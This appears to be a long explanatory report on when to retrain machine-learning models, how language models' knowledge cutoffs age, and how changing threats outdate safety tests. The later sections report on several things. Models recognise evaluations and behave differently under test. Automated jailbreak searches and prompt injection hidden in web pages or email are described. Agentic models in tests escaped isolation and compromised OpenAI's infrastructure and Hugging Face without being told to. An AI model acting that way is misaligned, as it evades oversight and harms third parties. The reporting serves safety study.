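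They tested UPF on five real datasets, including electricity prices, flight delays and wildlife photographs, and two synthetic ones. It had the lowest cost across the range of α on six of the seven. CARA had a slightly lower cost on flight delays, although they claim in the abstract that UPF did best on all seven. The margins varied widely. On the wildlife photographs, UPF's cost was 3.05, compared with 3.74 for ADWIN, the next-best method. On restaurant and hotel reviews, it was 0.1293, compared with 0.1294 for CARA.

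On the electricity data, the savings come from matching how often the model is retrained to the cost of retraining. When α was 0.1, the best schedule in hindsight retrained 5.6 times on average, UPF 2.5 times, ADWIN once and CARA's threshold rule 0.3 times. When α was 0.9, the best schedule never retrained and UPF almost never did, but ADWIN still retrained once because it ignores cost. Each trial had only eight decisions, so these results are weak evidence about years of operation. On the one dataset where Regol and colleagues tested UPF with a wrong α, only a large error raised the cost by more than 1%.

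*When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, a post from Cash App, the payments company where three of the five researchers work, lists what a user needs: a rough value for α and some records of past performance. A team that deleted its old models without testing them on later data lacks those records.

### Acting on the probability of a shift

Katz proposes a rule that needs no forecast of error rates. Retrain when

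P(shift) > churn cost ÷ bias cost

P(shift) is the team's estimated probability that the world has really changed. The churn cost is what the team wastes by retraining when nothing has changed, and the bias cost is what it loses by keeping a stale model. In Katz's example, the churn cost is about $1,000 and a stale model loses $500 a day. If the model would otherwise stay in service for ten more days, the bias cost is $5,000, and the team should retrain if P(shift) is above 20%. Katz advises raising the estimate around product launches and price changes, and demanding stronger evidence in quiet periods.

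The threshold is right only if retraining removes the whole loss. Katz's own list of costs is more careful and says that it avoids "most" of it. Write C for the churn cost, B for the bias cost and s for the share of the loss that retraining removes. Retraining then costs C + P(1 − s)B on average and waiting costs PB, so retraining is cheaper when

P > C ÷ (sB)

If retraining removes only half the loss, the threshold in the example rises from 20% to 40%. If it removes less than a fifth, the threshold is above 100%, so retraining is not justified even if the world has certainly changed. That can happen when there is too little new data to learn from. In the eBay experiment by Qu and colleagues, the updated detector caught less fraud than the frozen one, so s was negative.

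Katz corrects the premise in a later paper, *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (2026), which covers changes to a model's form as well as its weights. The paper defines the benefit of a change as the loss that the replacement actually deployed would avoid. In tests on 47,982 monthly data series, that benefit depended on how the replacement was chosen. After the same alarms, one cautious selection method improved forecasts at every horizon tested, while another, which picked the model that had scored best on recent data, made forecasts for the first month worse.

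The rule also needs a term for the harm a new model might do. Let h be the probability that it brings a harmful regression, meaning a fault the old model did not have, and H the cost of that fault until someone finds it and restores the old version. The team should then retrain when

P × s × B > C + h × H

Suppose retraining removes 80% of the loss but has a 5% chance of causing $20,000 of harm. The right-hand side doubles to $2,000, and the team should wait until a shift is 50% likely. Expected harm also lengthens the best interval for a fixed schedule, because each retraining could cause a regression. In the weekly example, a 5% chance of $100,000 of harm raises the cost of each retraining to $10,000 and the best interval from five weeks to seven. h is rarely known, but testing before release can limit it.

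Deciding how far ahead to look is also difficult. In *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026), Katz tests a rule that retrains when the expected loss from waiting one more period exceeds the cost of retraining. In the weekly example, this rule waits 13 weeks, until one week's extra errors cost more than $5,000, and the average bill is about $2,785 a week instead of $1,800. It waits too long because it counts only the next week's losses, while a stale model keeps losing money until someone replaces it.

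Katz's simulations fit this explanation. The one-period rule beat a well-tuned fixed schedule in 67 of 72 conditions, but it beat CUSUM, a method that adds up losses over time, in only six. A simpler alarm, tuned on simulated data, beat the schedule in all 72 conditions and cut the cost by about a third. It beat CUSUM in 58, by 2.5% on average. When retraining was very cheap, most of these advantages shrank or disappeared.

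The paper also describes a case at Airbnb, Katz's employer. After a change in payment policy on January 26, 2024, guests began booking closer to their stays. The alarm went off on March 8, which was 16 weeks before the next half-yearly retraining. Katz puts the cost of the alarm policy over two years at 36% of the schedule's. But he calculates cost from stale weeks and unnecessary retrainings, not forecast errors, and so assumes that retraining would have fixed the forecasts.

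### Schedules against alarms

Retraining on an alarm worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule in Katz's simulations, but schedules mostly did better in Dasari's 3,933 runs. Dasari compared never retraining with three retraining triggers: a fixed schedule, an error rate above a set threshold, and an ADWIN alarm. Each trigger could prompt at most 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. The data were simulated cases, network intrusion records, and records of whether borrowers repaid their loans, with drift starting halfway through. The table shows average accuracy on the simulated data after drift began, for models that stayed frozen between retrainings.

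| Trigger | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule also did best on average on both real datasets. On network intrusions it reached 84%, compared with 76% for the error threshold, 71% for ADWIN and 29% without retraining. The alarms did better only under recurring drift in the simulated data, and that difference could be due to chance.

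The alarms did worse because they used their retraining budgets poorly. The error threshold reacted to random variation and used 66% to 77% of its budget before the drift began. ADWIN was not sensitive enough and used only 30% of its budget under gradual drift.

No new retraining could start while another was in progress, so when the deployment delay was 520 steps and the schedule called for retraining every 500, every other retraining was skipped and a budget of 20 became about 10. Even so, going from the shortest to the longest delay in the main experiments lowered the schedule's accuracy by less than one point under abrupt or gradual drift. The error threshold improved under abrupt drift, from 49% to 72%, because the delay stopped it from using up its budget early. A simple rule against retraining twice in quick succession might therefore have removed much of the schedule's advantage.

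A more basic reason for caution about the ranking is that Dasari's policies had a fixed allowance and gained nothing by leaving retrainings unused. In Regol and colleagues' formula, each unused retraining saves α, so ADWIN might look better where retraining is expensive. Separating the effect of timing from that of frequency requires giving both policies the same number of updates. When Katz did this with the monthly series, a classic alarm based on forecast errors was no better than a schedule. A more elaborate signal beat its matching schedule by only 0.4% for forecasts 18 months ahead.

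Dasari also kept only datasets in which drift had done measurable harm. This excluded the card-fraud data, whose inputs had shifted without consistent harm. Fraud was so rare in that data that errors came in irregular bursts, and in 51 of 54 trial settings ADWIN used its whole budget on false alarms before the drift began. A team with similar data would gain little from any of the triggers, so the benefits in the table apply to models that drift is already known to harm.

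The largest effect in the study came from adjusting the model's weights slightly after every case, not from retraining triggers. With these small updates, never retraining worked about as well as any policy, and none of 54 comparisons showed a difference large enough to matter in practice. But every run used a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs, and gave it the correct answer immediately after each prediction. In a large neural network, the results of small updates and full retraining may differ much more. And a bank that waits weeks for customers to dispute charges could not update its fraud model after every purchase.

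### How often forecasters need to retrain

Shops that forecast demand often retrain their models whenever new sales figures arrive. *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) tested whether this helps, using ten kinds of model on daily sales at Walmart and weekly sales from online retailers. Each model learned from thousands of products at once, and the retraining intervals ranged from one week to a year.

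For forecasts of a single number, such as next week's sales, the retraining interval made little difference. Going a year without retraining generally raised the error by less than 5%, and on the weekly data, retraining less often improved accuracy. Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%, although the saving was much smaller for neural networks on the daily data. Forecasts of a range of likely sales, which shops use to decide how much spare stock to hold, needed more frequent retraining. On the daily data, the best interval was about two weeks for ranges and three to four weeks for single numbers.

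These results match the square-root formula's prediction for d close to zero. Zanotti attributes the models' stability to stable demand in both datasets and warns that other data may behave differently. The study also estimates the cost of computing but not the cost of forecast errors. For a retailer the size of Walmart, it estimates that computing would cost about $750,000 with weekly retraining and $250,000 with none. Slightly worse forecasts could cost such a retailer more in spoiled or missing stock than the $500,000 it would save on computing.

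Where the data do change, the evidence is mixed. *Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that predicts how much processing power and memory the Dutch bank ING's servers will need over the next two weeks. The bank retrains it monthly, because more frequent retraining would take too much computing and every new version needs validation. Retraining only when a detector found drift was about as accurate in most cases, with less retraining, but the monthly schedule was better where the data changed quickly. The test covered only 16 series from eight machines over nine months, and the bank hopes to extend the system much further.

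A hospital study suggests that retraining can improve a model, but that doing it more often adds nothing. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on records from the next six years. Without retraining, its average AUC was 0.875. Retraining every six months raised this to 0.893, and retraining every three months gave 0.892.

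### When a model spoils its own training data

All these calculations assume that new data is more accurate than old data, which can be false when people act on a model's predictions. Suppose that of 100 patients with certain warning signs, 40 would die without early treatment. A model flags them, doctors treat them early, and only 20 die. The hospital's records now show a death rate of 20%, so a model retrained on them will learn that the signs are half as dangerous as they really are. If doctors rely on the new model, some patients with these signs will miss the early treatment that kept the death rate down.

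Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this problem in 2023 with data from 130,000 critical care admissions at two health systems (HealthDay, 2023). They required each model to catch 90% of deaths, then measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged (Gotkine, *No Universally Effective Model-Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting*, 2023). A model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining (ACP Internist, *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, 2023). If its specificity had started at 80%, it would have fallen to between 73% and 49%, raising the share of survivors with false alarms from 20% to between 27% and 51%.

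One model can also distort the data another model relies on. In a second scenario, the hospital used a model that predicted acute kidney injury, then trained a new model to predict deaths. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When the hospital introduced both models at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. These effects were simulated, and their size in a real hospital would depend on how often doctors act on the predictions and how well the treatment works.

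The usual evidence for retraining is misleading in this situation. Successful treatment makes correct warnings look like false alarms, so the measured error rises and a drift detector may signal drift. Katz's check with a shadow model fails too, because a model fitted to recent records will match those records better than the deployed one does. Updating after every case, which worked well for Dasari, would train the model on the distorted outcomes even sooner. In the formula above, s is negative, and retraining more often makes matters worse.

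Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case. They recommend that hospitals track which patients a model's predictions have affected and that government agencies issue guidelines (Medical Xpress, 2023). Vaid considers the findings equally relevant outside medicine and warns of a "model-eat-model world" in which a carelessly deployed model can disrupt others and eventually itself (Mount Sinai, *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*).

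The team can use tracking to identify which patients' outcomes the model may have changed, but not to learn what would have happened without the model. Leaving those patients out of the training data would remove many of the highest-risk cases, much as eBay's other filters removed the most suspicious purchases from its fraud data. A bank can avoid this problem by letting through a small random sample of the purchases it would have blocked and accepting the losses as part of the cost of retraining. A hospital can rarely justify withholding a warning about a patient who may be dying, so it would have to estimate the effect of treatment from its records of who received it.

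## Knowledge cutoffs in language models

Retraining a large language model costs so much that developers let its knowledge age for months between versions. They tell users how old that knowledge is by publishing a knowledge cutoff, usually a single month for the whole model. Users assume that the model's knowledge covers everything up to that month.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) show in *Dated Data* that a model's stated knowledge cutoff can be wrong by years. For any body of text that changes over time, such as Wikipedia or the tax code, they define the effective cutoff as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. A model with one stated cutoff can therefore have different effective cutoffs for different subjects. In their example, a person asks a model with a stated cutoff of 2023 for tax advice, unaware that the model's version of the tax code dates from 2022.

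### Measuring the effective cutoff

The method in *Dated Data* relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A language model goes through a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the N tokens that actually follow had probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives each of four tokens a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2. If one of the four is the name of a new prime minister, and the model gives it only 0.05 because it learned the predecessor's name, the perplexity rises to 3.6. The version of an article that best fits what the model has learned should have the lowest perplexity.

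Cheng and colleagues took 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured the perplexity of several models on the opening of every version, discarded the most extreme 5% of scores in each month and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The low point is often broad, so they advise treating the cutoff as a range of dates. For news, where new articles appear but old ones rarely change, they grouped *New York Times* articles by month and looked for when perplexity starts to rise.

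The method needs no access to a model's training data, but the researchers chose models with public or well-described data so they could check the results. For three models trained on the Pile dataset, perplexity dropped around March 2020, the date of the dataset's Wikipedia copy. The RedPajama model, by contrast, best matched Wikipedia articles as they stood in mid-2019, even though its developers had included a copy from March 2023.

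"Dated Data" searches training data for text resembling Wikipedia articles to explain why a model's knowledge can be older than its stated cutoff. Most developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and its 2023 snapshots contain versions of articles from as far back as 2016. In RedPajama's data, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were from before 2023. Deduplication software often misses copies that differ by a few words or only by spaces, so an old version may appear several times and the newest only once. Excluding Wikipedia's own site doesn't help much. FalconRW's developers did so, but their model still matched the articles of about January 2020 because other websites had copied them.

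Removing duplicates from training data can even make a model's knowledge older. The Pile includes three copies of Wikipedia by design. Deduplicating the data for a version of Pythia, one of the three models, removed the extra copies and moved the effective cutoff back. A developer who wants a model to know the current version of something should therefore repeat that version in the training data.

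These results come from models released between 2021 and early 2024, and developers may since have learned to handle old copies better. A low perplexity on one version of an article doesn't prove that a model will answer from that version. A model may have its lowest perplexity on the 2019 version and still correctly name the winner of a 2022 match. The method also requires token probabilities, which providers of commercial models often withhold. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tests models' knowledge of recent events more directly.

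### Why the latest months are thinly covered

Even if an archive held no old copies, a model would be trained on less text about the months just before its cutoff, because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. Suppose people publish 100 web pages a month about an event for ten months. Training data with a cutoff at the end of June would include 600 pages about an event from early January but only 100 about one from early June.

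Legal questions show a similar pattern. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked language models about American court cases and found that the models did worst on the Supreme Court's oldest and newest decisions. They concluded that the models' best performance may lag several years behind current law, which is a serious limitation for lawyers because they usually need the latest ruling.

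Anthropic publishes two dates for this reason. The training data cutoff is when the data ends, and the reliable knowledge cutoff is the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 for both, but the dates can differ for older models. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the training data cutoff for Claude Haiku 4.5. The January 2025 date mentioned earlier for that model is probably its reliable knowledge cutoff.

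A model's own answer is a poor guide to its knowledge cutoff. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026) reports that the developers of Qwen, a Chinese model family, call such answers unreliable because they don't train the models to identify themselves. A model that infers its cutoff from how much its training data covered each month will also tend to guess too early, because the data contains little about the last few months.

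### Stated cutoffs and release dates

The table gives stated cutoffs for recent models and counts the gap in calendar months from the cutoff to the release.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | November 2026 | 5 |
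| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | September 2026 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | September 2026 | 6 |

The Claude cutoffs come from Anthropic's overview of its models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the exact cutoff date, April 30, 2026, and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the launch date, September 8. Google has since released several Gemini 4 models, but Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) don't list their cutoffs.

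Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) qualifies its stated cutoff with a warning that the model's knowledge of some subjects may stop at January 2025, like that of the rest of the Gemini 3 family. For those subjects, which the document doesn't name, the gap would be 20 months. Google probably updated an existing model with newer data on some subjects instead of pretraining a new one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the equivalent document for a model released in July, gives a cutoff of March 2026 with no such warning.

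A newer model does not always have newer knowledge. Fable 5.1 came out on September 1 and Fable 5.2 in November, both with a cutoff of June 2026. A customer who switches to Fable 5.2 gets a better model, but not more recent knowledge, so the switch helps if Fable 5.1 is outclassed but not if its knowledge is stale.

The gap also keeps growing after release. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, that model has a cutoff of January 2026 and will stay available until at least June 9, 2027, when its knowledge will be more than 16 months old. The same will happen to GPT-6 Astra on Amazon's cloud service, which will offer it until at least September 2027. Customers who pin a version for its predictable behaviour accept that its knowledge will age.

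### What outdated knowledge does

The most visible failure is a model that denies a widely known event. In January 2026, hours after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, a journalist asked four chatbots about the invasion. Wired's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* (2026) reports that Claude and Gemini searched the web and answered correctly, while ChatGPT and Perplexity said the invasion had not happened. One question on one morning doesn't show how common such denials are, but it does show that a chatbot with access to search may still answer from its training data.

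Such an error is easy to spot because the user already knows the truth, but a patient who asks about a treatment usually doesn't. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested eight language models on questions drawn from systematic reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. The test includes 512 questions on which the medical consensus has changed, and all eight models relied on outdated knowledge. That fits the findings of *Dated Data*, because the old advice has had years to spread across the web and the correction may appear in only a few places. A later cutoff would therefore not fix every such answer.

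Programmers face the problem of outdated model knowledge daily, because the libraries (collections of ready-made code) they build on change from version to version. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang et al., 2025) tested seven models on 28,125 code-completion prompts involving 145 functions that library developers had replaced. All the models sometimes suggested the old function, and the code already in the file influenced how often they did so. This is a particular problem for anyone modernising an old program, because the existing code is outdated.

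*GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) tested models on 328 programming problems, each for a stated version of a library, and checked the answers by running the code. The leading commercial models solved about half. Missing knowledge is again only part of the cause. A model may have been trained on material about several versions of a library without learning which function belongs to which version. Models have since become much better at programming, and agents that run their own code can now correct many of these errors because calling a removed function produces an error message.

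A program can work normally with a package version that has a known security flaw, so the developer may get no warning. If researchers discovered the flaw after the model's cutoff, its training data won't show that the version is unsafe. *State of Dependency Management 2025* (Endor Labs, 2025) found that only about one in five package versions recommended by AI coding assistants was safe, meaning that it existed and had no known vulnerability. Endor Labs sells tools for this problem, and the unsafe versions it counted include some that the assistants made up, which is a different fault from stale knowledge. A team can easily check every package against a public list of vulnerabilities before installing it, whichever model suggested it.

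### Where search is enough and where it fails

Search works best when the question obviously concerns the present and a short, authoritative answer exists. If someone asks for the price of a train ticket or the name of Japan's prime minister, the model can look it up and repeat it. Retraining would be a bad way to keep prices current, since they may change again before the new model is ready. Search also lets the user check the source. But it adds time and expense to each question, whereas training costs the same however many questions people ask.

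Search works less well when nothing in the question suggests that the answer may have changed. *LLMLagBench* warns that models with search may not recognise such questions, or may retrieve incomplete results. The word "now" is a clue in "Who is the prime minister now?", but "What dose of this drug should a child take?" contains no such clue. A model also has little to prompt it to look up an answer it has seen thousands of times. An operator can reduce the risk by requiring a search for whole categories of question, such as drug doses, tax rules and package versions, but somebody has to think of those categories in advance.

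A model may also reject correct information. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, had early access to Gemini 3 in November 2025 and couldn't persuade it that the year was 2025. TechCrunch's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025, and hilarity ensued* (2025) recounts that he showed it news articles, images and search results, and it accused him of faking them. He had forgotten to turn on its search tool, and when he did, the model accepted the date and apologised. Google's *Gemini models* lists a cutoff of January 2025 for the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, ten months before its release. The model evidently treated the end of its data as the present. Operators can prevent much of this by including the current date in the system prompt and a reminder that the model's knowledge is months old.

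*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested how six models weigh documents against memory by giving them altered documents on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, the model adopted the document's answer more than 60% of the time, though less often when the altered figure was further from the truth. Scepticism about implausible documents is useful against errors and fraud, but a surprising election result or a sharp price rise also looks implausible to a model with old data. Making models trust documents more would help with real news but also make them easier to fool with false reports.

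Search engines return old pages too. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *HoH* that outdated documents among the search results made models less accurate even when a current one was also present. Cheng and colleagues found the same problem in training data. Outdated search results may help explain why search products gave outdated voting information in the study of chatbots before the 2026 midterms. An operator who controls the document collection, such as a hospital with its own treatment guidelines, can delete superseded versions, but nobody can do that for the web.

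### Changing what the model knows

If search is not enough, a developer can change the model's weights. The smallest change is knowledge editing, which replaces a single fact. One well-known method does this without a new training run. The developer finds a layer that strongly affects what the model recalls about a subject, then adjusts that layer's weights so that the subject's name leads to the new answer.

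Facts are connected, however, and editing one often leaves related facts out of date. If a country gets a new president, the answers to questions about the president's spouse, party and birthplace change as well. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing*, tested this with 5,000 edits and found that leading methods failed to make consistent changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that as edits accumulated, models lost earlier edits and then their general abilities. Editing may suit a few isolated facts that a developer can't put in the prompt, but it cannot bring a model up to date with a year of news.

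Customers usually can't edit a commercial model's weights, but some providers let them fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples). Google Cloud has offered this for Gemini 3.8 Flash since November 2026. Fine-tuning is better suited to teaching a style or format than to teaching facts. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) found that models learned examples containing new facts slowly, and that as they learned them, they became more likely to invent answers to other questions.

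Continued pretraining is a much larger change, in which the developer resumes the original training process on newer text. It risks catastrophic forgetting, where a model loses old knowledge and abilities as it learns new material. *TiC-LM* (2025) tests ways to avoid this using 114 successive snapshots of Common Crawl covering more than a decade. It updates models on one snapshot after another and compares them with models trained from scratch on all the data up to a given date. It measures loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on text the models have not seen.

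Continued pretraining worked when each update mixed in a fixed share of older text, a method called replay, and used a lower peak learning rate than the update before. The learning rate controls how far each example moves the weights. The updated models reached about the same loss on general web text as models trained from scratch, and training the whole series from scratch took 2.6 times as much computing.

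The best amount of replay depended on the subject. Replay was essential for general web text but mattered less on some of the specialised tests, which covered Wikipedia, a question-and-answer site and software documentation. That makes sense for a software library whose old documentation is now wrong, because forgetting it is partly the aim. A developer who uses one setting for every subject will therefore keep too much old material in some or lose too much in others.

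These savings are real, but *TiC-LM* tested models far smaller than commercial ones, and a similar loss does not guarantee similar answers. The developer must also repeat at least some of the post-training and the safety tests, since further training can weaken safety behaviour. These expenses belong in the retraining cost c from the previous section and may well exceed the savings on computing.

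Training a new model from scratch lets a developer choose all the data again, remove outdated copies of documents and repeat current ones. It also brings improvements unrelated to fresh knowledge, which are usually the reason for doing it. If an operator's only complaint is outdated facts, searching a well-maintained set of documents is normally a better first step. New weights are easier to justify when outdated knowledge affects all of the model's work, as when a programming model keeps writing in the style of an abandoned library. Search can correct individual function calls, but it can't easily change the model's overall style.

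### What fresher training data costs

Newer web text contains more writing by language models. In *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, Graphite (2025) ran detection software on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a web archive that developers train on. It estimated that machines wrote about half of new articles by November 2024, after which the share levelled off. The exact share is uncertain because detectors make mistakes.

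Researchers disagree about whether training on machine-written text harms new models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and eventually the text became nonsense. But developers keep their human-written data when they train new models. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the original data and added machine-written text to it, and the collapse did not occur. Developers also use machine-written text on purpose. Anthropic (2026) lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data for its latest Claude models, which are better than their predecessors at most tasks.

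The evidence therefore does not support a general fear of machine-written text, but there is a narrower risk for knowledge cutoffs. If a model with a cutoff of January 2025 writes an article in 2026 without search, the article has a 2026 date but its information ends in January 2025. A developer who sorts text by date would mistake that information for new. If such articles are common enough, they could make a model's effective cutoff earlier, as old Wikipedia copies did for RedPajama.

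Newer text also contains more descriptions of safety tests, because researchers publish their scenarios and journalists and bloggers discuss them. A model that has learned what these tests look like may recognise one and behave better than it would in real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline and 0.5 for guessing. The study doesn't show how the models learned to do this, and many tests are easy to recognise because they look artificial.

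*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin et al., 2025) shows that training text can contribute to a model acting differently when it appears to be under test. The researchers continued a model's pretraining on documents describing how it behaved differently during tests and which clue revealed a test. After further training to reinforce the behaviour, the model behaved as described. The researchers wrote the documents for this purpose, so ordinary web text would probably have a weaker effect.

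Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes an early version of Opus 4 that sometimes repeated details from fictional scenarios in one of the company's safety experiments. Transcripts of the experiment had been published online and accidentally ended up in the training data. Anthropic noticed the problem before release and trained the model further to correct it.

Developers can limit a model's exposure to published tests without giving up fresh data. Some researchers mark their test materials with a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find the documents and remove them from training data. This works only if developers filter for the string and people who quote the tests copy it too. Keeping an old model doesn't fully prevent exposure either, because a model with web search can look up a description of the test while taking it.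 To measure how much a later cutoff matters, researchers would need to train two otherwise identical models, one with the published test descriptions and one without, and compare their behaviour on tests that neither has seen.

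## When new threats outdate a model's safety evidence

A safety test can lose its value even if the model has never read about it, because the threat environment (the attackers, methods, tools and targets that the test assumed) keeps changing after release. A rough formula shows where the changes act:

expected harm = attempts at misuse × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse a model and one in 1,000 succeeds, so the developer expects one success a year. If someone then publishes a method that works one time in 50 and every attempt uses it, the expected number rises to 20, even though the model has not changed. Repeating the original test would not reveal the increase, because the test uses only the original methods.

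### Four changes that leave the weights alone

New attack methods raise the chance that an attack on a deployed model will succeed. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that searches automatically for text that makes a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The researchers ran the search on models with public weights, and the text it found often worked on commercial models whose weights they could not see. A developer that had tested only attacks written by people did not know how well its model would resist this one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single test of a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because techniques for drawing out those abilities keep improving.

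New tools can expose a model to attacks that were not possible before. A model in a plain chat window reads only what its user types. Once it can browse the web or read email, it also reads text written by strangers, and Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that it may follow instructions hidden there. One of their demonstrations used Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. A successful attack can also do more harm if the model can send messages or spend money than if it can only write.

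New users bring skills and aims that the testers may not have considered. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used the company's programming tool to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, which passed its requests off as legitimate security testing. Evidence that a model is safe with one type of user doesn't establish that it is safe with another. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore has separate thresholds for models that help people with a basic technical background make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons and models that help well-funded teams develop new kinds.

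Each newly published flaw in widely used software gives an old model another target until people install the fix. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 tools and tested it on 15 publicly known flaws. It exploited 13 when given the published descriptions and only one without them. Most of the descriptions were newer than the model's knowledge cutoff. Web search, the usual remedy for outdated knowledge, also lets a model find these descriptions.

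Testers can misjudge which targets a model can reach. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, in which the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they also compromised its systems.

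### When stronger models make an old one matter less

Changes in the threat environment can also weaken the case for retiring an old model. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, withdrawing the model prevents little harm. A model's marginal risk is the expected harm while it is available minus the expected harm if it were withdrawn. Suppose an old model is used in 20 successful attacks a year, but without it the same people would use a newer model and succeed 19 times. The old model's marginal risk is then one attack a year.

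A newer model lowers the marginal risk of older models only if attackers can use its capabilities, as they can when it has few protections. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI judged in September 2026 that its Astra model, given the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards for it. If those safeguards work, Astra's release does little to lower the marginal risk of older models, and an attacker may prefer a weaker model with weaker filters.

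All three companies allow for this argument. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists as one consideration whether other public models are similarly capable and have few protections. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve a decision that relies heavily on marginal risk.

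Such limits are needed because every developer can make the same argument. If ten companies offer similar models, withdrawing one changes almost nothing, but withdrawing all ten might prevent a great deal of harm. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic partly guard against this problem by using a fixed comparison in their thresholds for dangerous abilities, so a model doesn't fall below a threshold just because its rivals have caught up. OpenAI compares a model's help with known biological or chemical threats with that of the tools available in 2021. Google uses a world without generative AI for its misuse thresholds, and Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best models of 2023 for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

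### A precedent in malware detection

Malware researchers have dealt with changing threats for much longer, and they found that their own tests had hidden the problem. Published detectors for malicious Android apps had near-perfect F1 scores, as high as 0.99. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) traced these inflated scores to two faults in how researchers chose their test data.

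One fault was that researchers often collected apps from several years and split them at random into training and test sets. If a malware family first appeared in 2016, some of its apps ended up in each set, and the detector got credit for recognising the family even though a detector trained in 2014 would have had no examples of it. The remedy is to make every training app older than every test app, and to take the harmless and malicious apps in each test from the same period. If they come from different periods, the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones.

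The other fault was using too much malware. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If half the test apps are malicious, 95% of its alarms are right and its F1 score is 0.95. If only a tenth are malicious, 68% of the same detector's alarms are right and its score is 0.79. This matters even more for filters on language models, because serious misuse is rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, fewer than 2% of the alarms from a filter with the same error rates are right.

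Pendlebury and colleagues tested three published detectors under realistic conditions on 129,000 apps from a period of more than three years. They summarised each detector's decline with a measure called area under time. For N monthly scores f(1) to f(N), it is

AUT = [1 ÷ (N − 1)] × Σ ½ × [f(k) + f(k + 1)], summed over k from 1 to N − 1

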